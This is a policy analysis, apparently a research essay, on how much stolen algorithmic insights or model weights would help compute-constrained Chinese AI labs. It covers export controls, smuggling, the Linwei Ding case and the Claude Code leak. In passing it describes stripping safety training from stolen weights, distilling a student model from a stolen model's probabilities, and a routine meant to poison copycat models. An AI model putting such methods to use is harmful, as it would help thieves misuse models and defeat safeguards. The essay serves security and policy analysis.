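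The largest models Gundlach and colleagues tested had 29 million parameters, so their figures for 2023 are extrapolated far beyond their experiments. More importantly for Chinese labs, both of the changes whose gains grew with scale are public, and every serious lab uses them. The post-2017 improvements to the Transformer that the group tested helped about equally at every model size. Muon may even lose some of its advantage in larger models, judging by the Stanford tests. Gundlach and colleagues did not test mixture of experts or reinforcement learning, which labs now rely on heavily, so nobody knows whether the leading labs' current secrets would be worth less to a lab with fewer chips.

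*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme possibility, in which capability equals

min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of a lab's algorithms and T is its training compute. Take a follower with T = 10 and a leader with T = 100. If A improves from 10 to 100, the leader's capability rises from 1,000 to 10,000 and the follower's stays at 100. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also suggests that past inventions favoured large scale because researchers with growing budgets were looking for inventions of that kind. If so, labs with few chips could look for different ones, and DeepSeek's work on smaller caches and eight-bit training seems to be an example.

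A follower can still improve despite a steady tenfold gap in compute. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that smaller developers eventually catch up if they share in some of the field's progress, though this could take much longer if the leaders keep their innovations secret. One reason is that extra compute brings diminishing returns. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, ten times as much compute reduced the avoidable part of a Transformer's prediction error by about a fifth, so the absolute improvement shrinks as the error gets smaller. Even a small difference in error may still determine whether a model can complete a long task.

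The tenfold gap may grow. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and is growing about fourfold a year, according to an estimate on Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page. Chinese labs would have to match that growth just to keep the gap at tenfold. Tang Jie, whom Epoch AI identifies as the head of Zhipu, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

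### Chips in China

Chinese labs bought some of their chips legally. For about a year after October 2022, Nvidia could sell them the H800 and the A800, a similarly modified version of the A100. Nvidia reported more than $9 billion in sales to China over that year, though this includes some chips that have little to do with AI. According to reporting cited by CSIS, buyers had almost no reason to smuggle chips on a large scale while they could buy such good ones legally.

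Smuggling increased after the government closed that gap. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide mostly because so little is known about the smuggling. Even the low end is about five times the 2,048 chips DeepSeek used to train V3, but smuggled chips go to many buyers, and a large training run needs thousands in one place.

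China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which makes it easier to run less efficient chips. But as Qian points out, plentiful electricity cannot make up for a shortage of chips or memory.

Huawei's Ascend processors are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Ascend chips after the success of R1. DeepSeek tried to train R1's planned successor on them but had repeated technical problems, and it could not complete a successful training run even after Huawei sent a team of engineers. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend chips for running the model. The newspaper's sources said the training problems were the main reason DeepSeek missed a planned May launch, though slow data labelling also contributed.

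Huawei's own researchers had reported training a 135-billion-parameter model, Pangu Ultra, on 8,192 Ascend chips a few months earlier, so the trouble was not simply that the chips can't train a large model. DeepSeek's engineers had spent years learning the peculiarities of Nvidia hardware, including how many bits it keeps when it adds up products, and much of that knowledge was useless on another company's chip. Cohen and Levinthal argued that absorptive capacity depends partly on familiarity with one's own systems, so a good lab can lose some of that capacity when it has to change equipment.

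Chinese labs have made some progress since then. DeepSeek tested part of V4's software on both Nvidia and Huawei chips and reported similar speed-ups. According to AFP's *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, published in The Straits Times, by November 2026 DeepSeek was reportedly training its next flagship on Huawei chips, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had said the next generation of Qwen was training on Alibaba's own chips. If either model turns out well, it will show that the labs have solved the technical problem. They would still need enough Chinese chips, and a person familiar with Moonshot's operations told Reuters that capacity in China could not replace what the company rents abroad.

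### Rented chips and the November 2026 rule

Several labs have relied on other companies' data centres. MiniMax's prospectus describes a "light-asset" strategy in which it owns no training clusters or meaningful computing power, according to ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*. Z.ai appears to do most of its training on rented machines. Moonshot also rents, preferring overseas providers. Such rentals were generally legal.

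The American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 changed that. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of total processing performance, counted across linked data centres. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it wanted to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026).

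One gets a chip's total processing performance by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. For an H100 using 16-bit numbers, that is

989 × 16 = 15,824

so the limit is equivalent to about 758 H100s. The H800 has the same rating, and the cluster that trained V3 would exceed the limit 2.7 times over. A lab that stayed within the limit could repeat V3's training in about five months instead of two. A model with Kimi K3's 104 billion active parameters would take more than a year on the same amount of text, assuming that the chips ran equally efficiently. The limit therefore leaves room for a good many experiments but makes it very slow to train a new flagship.

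The rule can also apply to chips already in a data centre, if the operator starts using them for a restricted customer. It covers customers that train models on behalf of Chinese companies, and existing providers have 90 days to get a licence, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS considers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil likely routes for diversion, so shipments of advanced chips to those countries now need a licence too, with an exception for American companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

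The 90 days run until mid-February 2027, so the full effect will come later. But Moonshot has already abandoned a $150 million deal for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information, as cited by The Business Times. It is looking for capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. One person familiar with the company estimated that its next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until about mid-2027. Another said that Z.ai's GLM-5.5 could be delayed until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

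These are anonymous forecasts from people with an interest in how Washington sees the rule. The forecast for Moonshot is also less dramatic than it sounds. Moonshot usually puts out a major release every six months, but K3 came a year after K2, with K2.5 in between, so a K4 in mid-2027 would keep to the same one-year interval. If Moonshot also had to skip the release between K3 and K4, it would lose six months of improvement that its customers had come to expect.

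### Labs that dropped out

Judging Chinese labs' skill by DeepSeek, Moonshot and Qwen risks overstating it, because those labs get attention for having succeeded. A list made before anyone knew which labs would succeed is a fairer sample. In 2024, Chinese investors and journalists called six start-ups the country's "AI tigers": Zhipu (now Z.ai), Moonshot, MiniMax, StepFun, Baichuan and 01.AI. Two of the six have since stopped competing at the frontier of general-purpose models.

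01.AI, whose early models closely followed Llama, stopped pre-training very large models around the start of 2025. Some of its engineers went to Alibaba, and its founder, Kai-Fu Lee, said that only large companies could afford to keep training models of that size. 01.AI then began selling business software that runs on DeepSeek's models. Baichuan turned to medicine and built its M2 model, released in August 2025, by further training one of Alibaba's Qwen models instead of pre-training its own.

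01.AI seems to have dropped out because its next model would have cost much more, while DeepSeek and Alibaba were giving away models that were nearly as good or better. It did not obviously fail for lack of skill, since its Yi-Lightning model ranked sixth in Arena's user votes in October 2024, and Lee said the company had trained it on 2,000 chips for about $3 million. Baichuan's case is less clear, because its general models had never been as prominent.

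Other labs had plenty of chips and still did badly. Meta had far more than any Chinese lab, yet its Llama 4 models disappointed developers in 2025, and Epoch AI says the company reportedly discussed abandoning the largest of them. Epoch AI also thinks xAI used compute inefficiently on Grok 3 and Grok 4. In China, four technology groups had as many advanced chips in 2022 as High-Flyer, DeepSeek's parent company, but DeepSeek was the one that surprised the industry.

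Few labs anywhere can use chips well, and this ability helps explain why some do better than others with similar resources. The leading Chinese labs have it, and for them compute is scarcer than skill. DeepSeek trained most of its staff in China and has kept its core team together. Several labs have independently reproduced and improved difficult techniques. When these labs fall behind schedule, insiders complain about chips, American models and money, and hardly ever about a shortage of people who understand the methods. Insiders have an obvious reason not to blame their own staff, but the size of the gap in experiment budgets supports their account.

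A long chip shortage could eventually make skill scarce too. Engineers learn how very large training runs fail by running them, and Qian's account suggests that some of the best researchers would go where they can do that. If Chinese labs fall several generations behind in the size of the runs they can attempt, they may lose the experience they need to understand what the leaders are doing. Cohen and Levinthal expected lockout to begin this way.

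## What a stolen algorithmic insight would be worth to these labs

A lab with skilled researchers and few chips can understand many more ideas than it has the compute to test. Stolen insights would be unusually useful to such a lab because it could learn from them which ideas are worth testing. But its researchers' skill also gives it a good chance of finding those insights without stealing them.

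### Compact and portable know-how

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, defines an algorithmic insight as a new technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system, for instance by making it more efficient, more capable or easier to deploy. The definition includes the practical details of making an idea work, but not model weights, raw datasets or general knowledge that is already public.

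Their examples cover both training and running a model. For pre-training, they list the Transformer, better optimisers, ways of cleaning text, and scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more data, parameters and compute. Post-training examples include reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer. Examples for running a finished model include storing its numbers in fewer bits and speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and the large one checks it.

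Some of these insights take only a few sentences to explain, whereas a complete training pipeline may need tens of thousands of lines of code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between an insight's value and how hard it is to protect. They write that the attention mechanism behind the Transformer could leak through an overheard phone call. Many insights also work across different models and chips, so a lab can keep using them in every model it trains.

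All the detailed examples come from published papers, because RAND could not reasonably list the companies' current secrets. Today's secrets may be less compact than the Transformer, a single idea with an unusually large effect. DeepSeek's and Moonshot's recent models depend on many smaller changes that their engineers had to fit together.

### Claims about years of progress

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that theft of insights could "compress years of AI progress", though they do not try to estimate the effect of any particular theft. They add that a stolen training recipe is valuable only to someone with the compute, data and engineers to use it.

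DeepSeek's V3 and R1 have been cited as examples of algorithmic insights offsetting a shortage of hardware. The models are good evidence that such insights are valuable, but DeepSeek seems to have built them with public methods and its own research, so they don't show how much stolen insights would have added.

Their other example is RLHF, which they argue a thief could have used to improve every language model it trained afterwards, had it obtained the method before publication. But researchers published the core method in June 2017, the same month Google researchers published the Transformer. A thief who took it earlier would have had no large language model to use it on. The example shows that an insight can be worth little until the technology it applies to exists.

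In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made the bolder claim that American algorithmic secrets would be worth as much to China as a computing cluster ten or more times larger. He reasoned that better methods improve compute efficiency about 3.2-fold a year, so several years of secrets would amount to a 10- to 100-fold advantage by the time labs built artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people). By comparison, he thought export controls raised Chinese labs' computing costs perhaps threefold. He expected American labs to be years ahead if they kept their secrets, and thought that failing to keep them was probably the most likely way for China to stay competitive.

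Epoch AI is much more sceptical about the value of copying, although it was writing about gossip, job moves and reconstruction from public information, not theft. It doubts that such spillovers can make up for a tenfold difference in compute. A lab that learns a method still has to run experiments and train a new model, and American labs also learn from Chinese ones.

A stolen American secret would mostly help the Chinese labs, because the leading ones already publish many of their methods. Epoch AI's point about learning in both directions therefore does not apply to theft. A lab that stole a secret would still need experiments and training runs to use it. If the leader has ten times the compute and a secret that doubles its efficiency, it is effectively 20 times ahead, and stealing the secret only reduces that lead to ten times.

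### How fast methods improve

The RAND report relies on an estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, efficiency grew 2^(12/8) = 2.8-fold a year, close to Aschenbrenner's figure. Both figures describe the general trend in training efficiency. Aschenbrenner separately counted the gains from "unhobbling", his term for removing obstacles that stop a model from using abilities it already has.

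Estimates of the efficiency gained in catching up are higher than the general trend. They compare the training compute of the first model to reach a given benchmark score with the lowest training compute of any later model that matches it. Informal estimates of this kind suggest gains of about 16 to 60 times a year, but they vary widely with the choice of models. They can also overstate later developers' efficiency, because those developers may have tuned their models for the benchmark, distilled a stronger model, or shifted some of the computation from training to when the model answers. The Institute for Progress's figure for training efficiency, at least tenfold a year, lies between the general trend and these estimates.

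The threefold figure is a better guide to the value of a theft than the higher catch-up rate, which includes published methods, distillation and everything else a follower gets without stealing. At threefold a year, a lab that obtained a full year of the leader's unpublished methods would become about three times as efficient, and it would need about two years' worth for a tenfold gain.

The size of the present gap gives a rough check on whether American labs have that many secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that the compute used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year. Together with threefold better methods, that makes effective compute grow about 15-fold a year. A seven-month lag therefore corresponds to a gap of

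15^(7/12) = 4.9 times

in effective compute. If Chinese labs have a tenth of the leaders' computing power, the shortage of chips more than accounts for this gap and leaves nothing for secret methods to explain.

But distillation may make the difference look smaller than it is. The Institute for Progress estimates that the lag would be 15 months without it. In that case the gap would be about 30-fold, and secret methods could account for a factor of three. If effective compute also grows 40-fold a year, the gap would be about 100-fold, which leaves a factor of ten for secrets. Aschenbrenner's tenfold claim is therefore possible today, but only with high estimates of both growth and distillation. The calculation also leaves out any method that American labs have not yet put into a product, because it uses released models.

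Aschenbrenner would expect a steady lag if American secrets were leaking, so the lag does not refute him. But the published work of DeepSeek, Moonshot and Qwen accounts for much of their progress without theft. He underestimated how well Chinese labs would do by reading, testing and improving public research.

### Where the friction argument still holds

Gilli and Gilli's point about tacit knowledge does not hold for insights that can be stated briefly. Several Chinese labs reproduced o1's reasoning from little more than a hint, and the clip setting that DeepSeek found for GRPO by experiment could be written in one line.

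Tacit knowledge matters much more for a complete training system than for a single algorithmic insight. When DeepSeek struggled to train on Huawei's chips, even Huawei's engineers could not solve the problem. A stolen manual would probably have helped less than they did.

In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (2026), testimony to a US government commission on China, Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University, who studies AI and cybersecurity, partly agrees with the friction argument. He said that China gains more from stealing the knowledge that makes a blueprint work than from stealing the blueprint. His example was the machine that prints the finest patterns on chips, which needs engineers with decades of experience to keep it running. But he added that companies are now writing this kind of knowledge down so that AI agents can use it. He gave no measure of how far this has gone, but AI labs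 use such agents heavily, so they may be writing down their tacit knowledge faster than most companies.

The leading Chinese labs would mainly need more chips to use a stolen method, because they already have base models, training software and staff who know how to use them. Much of this foundation is also similar from one lab to the next. A stolen method could still need changes before it worked with the rest of a lab's model, as Muon did in Kimi K2.

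DeepSeek, Moonshot and Qwen have all repaired and extended other people's methods, so they are not weak recipients. A new start-up or a state institute with little experience of training large models may still be one. Lindsay's worry about organisation also remains, because the public record shows labs learning from papers and products, not from a spy agency. An agency would have to recognise which of thousands of files mattered and get them to the right team. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a thief who can't use an insight may pass it on or sell it to someone who can.

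### When the lab would have learned it anyway

The best argument against valuing stolen insights highly is that a capable lab would soon find or infer them itself. That happened with o1's reasoning method, and CSIS reported that some American companies had found some of DeepSeek's techniques before it published them. Labs working on the same problem with similar tools may soon reach the same insights.

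A simple example shows how this affects the value of theft. Let month 0 be when an American lab first gets a method working. A Chinese lab steals the method in month s and needs I months to implement it. Without the theft, it would have learned the method in month D and then needed the same I months. In month L, something better makes the method obsolete. The lab benefits from the theft from month s + I until the earlier of D + I and L:

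months gained = min(D + I, L) − (s + I)

If the result is negative, the lab gains nothing. These numbers are purely illustrative, with s = 2 and L = 18 throughout:

| Recipient and secret | I | D | Benefit starts | Benefit ends | Months gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak lab | 15 | 18 | Month 17 | Month 18 | 1 |
| Capable lab, secret easy to infer | 3 | 6 | Month 5 | Month 9 | 4 |
| Capable lab, secret hard to infer | 3 | 14 | Month 5 | Month 17 | 12 |

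The weak lab gets the method working just before it becomes obsolete, as the friction argument predicts. The capable lab gains more from the same theft. It gains only four months if it would have worked out the method by month 6 anyway, but a year if the secret is hard to infer.

Speed of implementation matters here because the method soon becomes obsolete. If L were 60 instead of 18, the weak lab would gain 16 months, more than the capable lab gains in either case, because the weak lab would otherwise have learned the method so late. When a method doesn't become obsolete before the lab would have implemented it anyway, I cancels out and the gain is D − s. So absorptive capacity multiplies the value of a leak, as in Cohen and Levinthal's model, but it also brings forward the date by which the lab would have learned the method without one.

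The example may overstate the gain from stealing a method that the lab would have discovered by experiment. The lab may already have the method working in its own trials by month 6, instead of needing three more months, so the theft would gain it one month instead of four. But a lab might never find some methods on its own, and for those the benefit would last until month 18.

A lab's gain also depends on how much the method improves efficiency. At the 15-fold growth rate, doubling a lab's efficiency is worth about three months of progress at the frontier. Most of the inventions Gundlach and colleagues tested gave less than a doubling. A typical stolen insight would therefore bring a lab less than three months closer to the leader, and the gain would last only until the lab would have had the method anyway. To gain years of progress, a lab would need to steal many insights, or one as important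 as the Transformer.

### Which secrets are hard to infer

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the word "observability" for how easily outsiders can detect an insight. They give reasoning models as an example of an idea that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer, and a subtle training trick as one that may leave no visible sign. The record of the Chinese labs suggests roughly these ratings:

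| Kind of insight | Main obstacle for a capable lab | Can outsiders infer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that an approach works, such as long reasoning | Very little, if it has a strong base model | Yes, once a product uses it |
| Cheaper ways to run a model | Writing software for its own chips | Partly, from price and speed |
| New architectures and optimisers | Tests and a new pre-training run | Rarely in detail |
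| Recipes for selecting and mixing training data | Getting and processing similar data | Rarely |
| Settings and failures found in large experiments | Checking that they apply to its own model | Hardly ever |
| Software for a rival's own chips | Rewriting most of it | Hardly ever |

The insights that best fit the 12-month case are data recipes, methods that make pre-training cheaper, and the results of large experiments. Using the finished model reveals almost nothing about them, but a capable lab that obtained them could apply them quickly, though changes to pre-training would have to wait for the next training run. Software for a rival's chips is just as hard to infer but much less useful to a lab with different chips.

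Records of another lab's failed experiments may be especially valuable to a lab with few chips. A list of ideas that OpenAI had tried and rejected would let a lab like Z.ai use its much smaller supply of compute to test better ones. Export controls may make this kind of theft more attractive because they limit a lab's ability to find out for itself what works. Such a lab may struggle to discover techniques that help only in very large training runs, but it would also gain less from stealing them.

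American labs now publish less, which makes their training methods harder to infer. Google and OpenAI published many of the field's main ideas, including the Transformer and scaling laws. But OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 withheld the model's size, architecture, training data and training method. Aschenbrenner wrote in *Situational Awareness* that nearly everything had been public until a couple of years earlier, and that the leading labs had since stopped publishing their advances. D in the example has therefore probably moved later for methods that leave no trace in the product.

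He expected this secrecy to put a few American labs far ahead. But the lag has so far stayed within the range of earlier years, so the secrets have not been enough to produce that divergence. Chinese labs' publications may have replaced part of what American labs stopped sharing, distillation may have made up for methods they lacked, and some secrets may have leaked.

### Thefts and leaks on the public record

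According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, former Google software engineer Linwei Ding took more than two thousand pages of confidential material between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's custom AI chips, its systems of graphics processors, the software that coordinates thousands of chips, and a custom network card. While still at Google, Ding founded a company in China and told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

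In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. The Justice Department called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. But Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stood. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September to 12 months minus one day in prison, more than the standard range of zero to six months.

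The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Ding's company, Zhisuan, looks more like the weak recipient in the friction argument than like DeepSeek. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a company document about Google's computing platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". That would have been very hard for a start-up. Much of the material concerned chips that Google designs for itself, so a lab using Nvidia or Huawei hardware would have had to adapt whatever it could use. Chip designs also mostly fall outside RAND's definition of algorithmic insights, though methods for coordinating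 thousands of chips in a training run would count.

Zhisuan developed a software platform for training AI models, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. In October 2026 the US State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the start-up programme MiraclePlus and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. The department said MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan its early funding, which MiraclePlus denies. As reported, neither the criminal case nor the sanctions connect Google's files to a model from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba or another leading Chinese lab.

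The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in his August ruling, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, but at sentencing he called it a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". Either way, a theft by an engineer trying to start his own company is poor evidence of what a state intelligence service could deliver to an established lab.

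Other incidents involved material closer to algorithmic insights. In July 2024 The New York Times reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of its technology from an employee discussion forum. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models, and the company's executives believed the hacker had no known ties to a foreign government. Around the end of March 2026, the source code for Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, leaked. The code included a routine meant to poison models built to copy Anthropic's product, and Lohn thought Chinese readers would have spotted that routine. RAND counts the software built around a model as a possible source of insights, but a product's code does not necessarily reveal how the company trains its models.

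The main American accusations against the leading Chinese labs concern distillation and banned chips. None of them, as reported, traces a technique in a Chinese model to a stolen secret. China's commerce ministry told reporters that the country's achievements have "nothing to do with the so-called 'stealing of trade secrets'", according to the Associated Press.

The lack of public evidence is a weak reason to rule out theft. A lab that obtained one useful sentence could run its own trials, write its own code and publish a paper that looked like independent research. Intelligence agencies may also know of undisclosed cases.

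Assuming that everything has leaked would be equally wrong. Aschenbrenner quotes the investor Marc Andreessen as saying he assumed China was getting nightly downloads of all American AI research and code. If Chinese labs had been receiving and using OpenAI's work at that rate, they could have started on reasoning models well before the company announced o1. Their first previews of such models came ten or eleven weeks after the announcement, which fits a response to public information at least as well as it fits leaks.

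## Whether stolen weights matter less to these labs

A lab has to turn a stolen method into a model, whereas stolen weights are already a model. A lab with skilled researchers needs stolen weights less, because it can build something nearly as good without stealing anything, but it can also do more with them than a weaker lab could.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of anyone stealing model weights as of December 2025. The arguments below about what these labs could do with stolen weights are therefore based on how they have used other material.

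### What the file gives a lab

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a frontier model's weights as "immediate, deployable capability". A lab that stole them would need chips and suitable software, but it would not have to repeat the research or training. It could train the model further for its own purposes. Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short and admittedly hasty blog post, points out that the lab could also remove the safety training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests.

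Stolen weights would also be more useful for training a student model than an online service, which returns only text and can block suspicious accounts. A lab with the weights could record the model's full next-token probabilities for as many questions as it liked. It could also have the stolen model score every token of the student's own attempts, including the mistakes.

The weights reveal less about how to build a model. The Chinese labs could certainly learn from the architecture they show, but weights contain no list of training data, no training schedule and no record of failed experiments. However, Banerjee suggests that if a company trained a model on its internal documents, a thief might be able to extract trade secrets by prompting it. A commenter on his post doubted that current models contain such information.

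A lab with stolen weights has one very good model but little idea of how to make the next one. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner wrote that stealing GPT-4 without the recipe would not help China much. He thought American labs had to protect their algorithmic secrets years before their weights, because the labs were already developing the methods that later models would need.

### Why a capable lab might not bother

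The capability lag limits how much a lab can gain by stealing a released model. A lab that would have matched the model on its own in six and a half months gains at most that much time. If obtaining the weights and getting them running takes two months, the gain falls to four and a half months. A lab three months behind would gain only one month.

Banerjee thinks other countries might pay over $100 million for a stolen frontier model, but that they have little reason to if anyone can download a model only a couple of months behind. Chinese labs release most of those downloadable models, which lowers the price of the weights they might steal.

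Weights also lose value quickly. Ord (2025) estimates in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that the cost of training a model to a given level of capability falls about fourfold a year as algorithms and chips improve. At that rate, a lab could match a model that cost $500 million to train for about $220 million seven months later, and for $125 million after a year. An insight can stay useful for longer because the lab can apply it to each new model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this a "generative advantage" and think it can make some insights more valuable than any single model.

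A Chinese lab would also have trouble using a stolen model openly. Most of these labs win users by publishing their weights, and publishing a rival's would probably expose the theft. Banerjee describes one way to detect a stolen model, in which the developer trains its model to respond to a secret phrase and then tries the phrase on any suspected copy. He also argues that selling access would be unprofitable, because the original developer has more chips and lower costs.

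Lohn doubts that China is trying to have the most capable model. He thinks American companies are racing towards artificial general intelligence regardless of cost, while China is trying to get its models widely used by offering free ones that are good enough for many purposes. He still thinks China has reasons to steal AI technology, but calls its incentives mixed. His description fits Moonshot and Z.ai less well than some other labs, since both have been building models with around 3 trillion parameters.

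### Weights as stored computing power

The case for not bothering to steal weights depends on the lab being able to train a comparable model within months, which takes chips. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* describes weights as the product of large investments in data, algorithms and computing power. A thief gets the result of all that spending. The leading Chinese labs are shorter of chips than of skill, so stolen weights would give them the product of computing power they lack.

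Ord gives rough figures of 10¹² parameters and 10¹³ training tokens for a GPT-4-level model. By the usual rule of thumb, training it takes

6 × 10¹² × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁵ operations

A data centre with about 758 H100s, the limit set by the American rule of November 2026, would need more than seven years to do this at the speed DeepSeek's chips reached with V3. It would still need about nine months if the model were a mixture of experts that used a tenth of its parameters for each token. Chinese labs have since surpassed GPT-4 with far less computation, but both they and their American rivals have moved on to larger models.

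Other evidence also suggests that training compute is scarce. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much computing power as China's whole AI industry. Semafor's *Chinese tech grapples with compute shortage* reports that Moonshot had to piece together capacity from several cloud providers while developing K3.

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, written in early 2025, Brundage argues that weights still matter, although some people had concluded otherwise from DeepSeek's R1. Even if DeepSeek had reproduced o1 for a few million dollars, he wrote, OpenAI's newer GPT-4.5 had certainly cost far more and would be much more capable after large-scale reinforcement learning. He expected training runs to cost billions of dollars eventually, so there would always be some weights that a rival could not cheaply replace.

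Stolen weights save training compute only if the lab uses them instead of training its own equivalent. Baichuan did this legally when it built its medical model on Qwen's open weights. A stronger lab could build on a stolen model and use its chips for reinforcement learning, which it already does well. The result would depend heavily on the base model, since DeepSeek's training approach worked much better on V3-Base than on a smaller Qwen model. A lab as good at post-training as DeepSeek could therefore get more out of a stolen base model than a less skilled thief.

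The chip shortage also weakens the argument that stolen weights matter less because the lag is short. If the new limits on chips and distillation widen the lag to nine months, as Ahmed warned they might, a stolen model would put a lab up to nine months ahead of where it would otherwise be.

### The cost of running the model

A lab that steals a model also needs chips for inference, which means running the model. Ord argues that weights lose value as models get more of their ability from long reasoning during inference. The thief avoids the cost of training but still has to pay for all the reasoning.

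His estimate of a model's lifetime computation, leaving out post-training and constant factors, is

N × D + d × N × I

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, d is the number of questions people ask and I is the number of tokens the model writes per answer. Theft saves the first part of the sum. The share of the total that it saves is therefore

D ÷ (D + d × I)

With Ord's 10¹³ training tokens and 1,000 tokens per answer, running the model costs as much as training it after 10 billion questions. The table shows what happens with longer answers or fewer questions:

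| Use of the stolen model | Questions | Tokens per answer | Running cost ÷ training cost | Share of computation saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public service, short answers | 10 billion | 1,000 | 1 | 50% |
| Public service, long reasoning | 10 billion | 100,000 | 100 | 1% |
| Private use, long reasoning | 1 million | 100,000 | 0.01 | 99% |

The true savings in operations would be somewhat higher, because training a model takes about three times as many operations per token as running it. This correction changes the shares to 75%, 3% and 99.7%. On the other hand, chips are usually less efficient at generating text than at training.

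Ord's argument therefore holds for a thief who wants to compete with ChatGPT, and he limits it to use on about that scale. It doesn't hold for a lab that wants the model only for its own use. The private use in the last row is 100 billion tokens, about as much as Epoch AI thinks MiniMax could have obtained from Claude. A lab could generate that much training data from a stolen model for about 1% of what the model took to train. It would also need few chips to start. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario, estimates that a frontier model's file is about 2 terabytes. That would fit in the memory of 25 H800s, though the model would need more memory for its cache.

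A general chip shortage doesn't change these percentages, because it makes both training and running the model more expensive. A shortage of chips suited to training matters more. A lab may have chips that can run a model but are poor at training one, such as Nvidia's H20s or, in DeepSeek's experience, Huawei's processors. Stolen weights would be especially valuable to such a lab, because it could run a model that it could never train on those chips, and inference doesn't need thousands of chips in one place.

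But the Chinese labs are short of inference capacity too. Within days of K3's launch, demand neared Moonshot's limits and the company stopped taking new subscribers, according to The Korea Times' *Kimi K3 developer suspends new subscriptions amid compute constraints* (2026). Justin Lin, who led Qwen's development, said in January 2026 that "just meeting delivery demands consumes most of our resources", as quoted in Mint's *Chinese AI developers say they can’t beat America without better chips*.

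In 2025 a second article, Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*, explained that when DeepSeek or Moonshot publishes a model, companies abroad with better chips can run it for users whom the lab cannot serve. A lab could hardly publish a stolen model, so it would have to run every copy itself. Judging by the prices AISI compared, American models may well need more computing power than the lab's own. A lab that replaced its own model with a stolen one might therefore serve fewer customers.

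### Models that outsiders cannot try

The Chinese labs have learned a lot from using American models. They can see what is possible, guess at the method and train on their answers. None of this works if the developer keeps the model to itself. Lohn told the US-China commission in April 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos was not available to try, so if China wanted to know what the model could do, "they have to steal it".

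That was an exaggeration even then, since Anthropic had described the model publicly and some outside users had access. It became less true within weeks, when Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, in June. American agencies say Moonshot used Fable 5's answers to train K3. Lohn's point works better as the general claim that the longer a company holds back a model, the longer its rivals have to do without its answers.

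A lab can also gain more by stealing a model before its release. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview six weeks before the announcement. A lab that copied the weights on the first day and got them running quickly would have had the model about a year before scaling01 forecasts that a Chinese lab will match it, which is roughly twice the usual lag. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, similarly describes unreleased internal models as a greater risk than the public ones that get most of the attention.

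Cyber capability gives a government its own reason to want such a model. K3 was well behind the best American models in the AISI and CAISI tests. A company may also hold back a model, or make it refuse certain requests, because it is good at attacking software. According to Lohn, AI developers are more attractive targets because they have also accumulated thousands of newly discovered, unfixed software flaws. An intelligence agency could use a stolen model without giving it to a commercial lab. In that case, how well DeepSeek or Moonshot can absorb technology would hardly matter.

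### Weights that can do research

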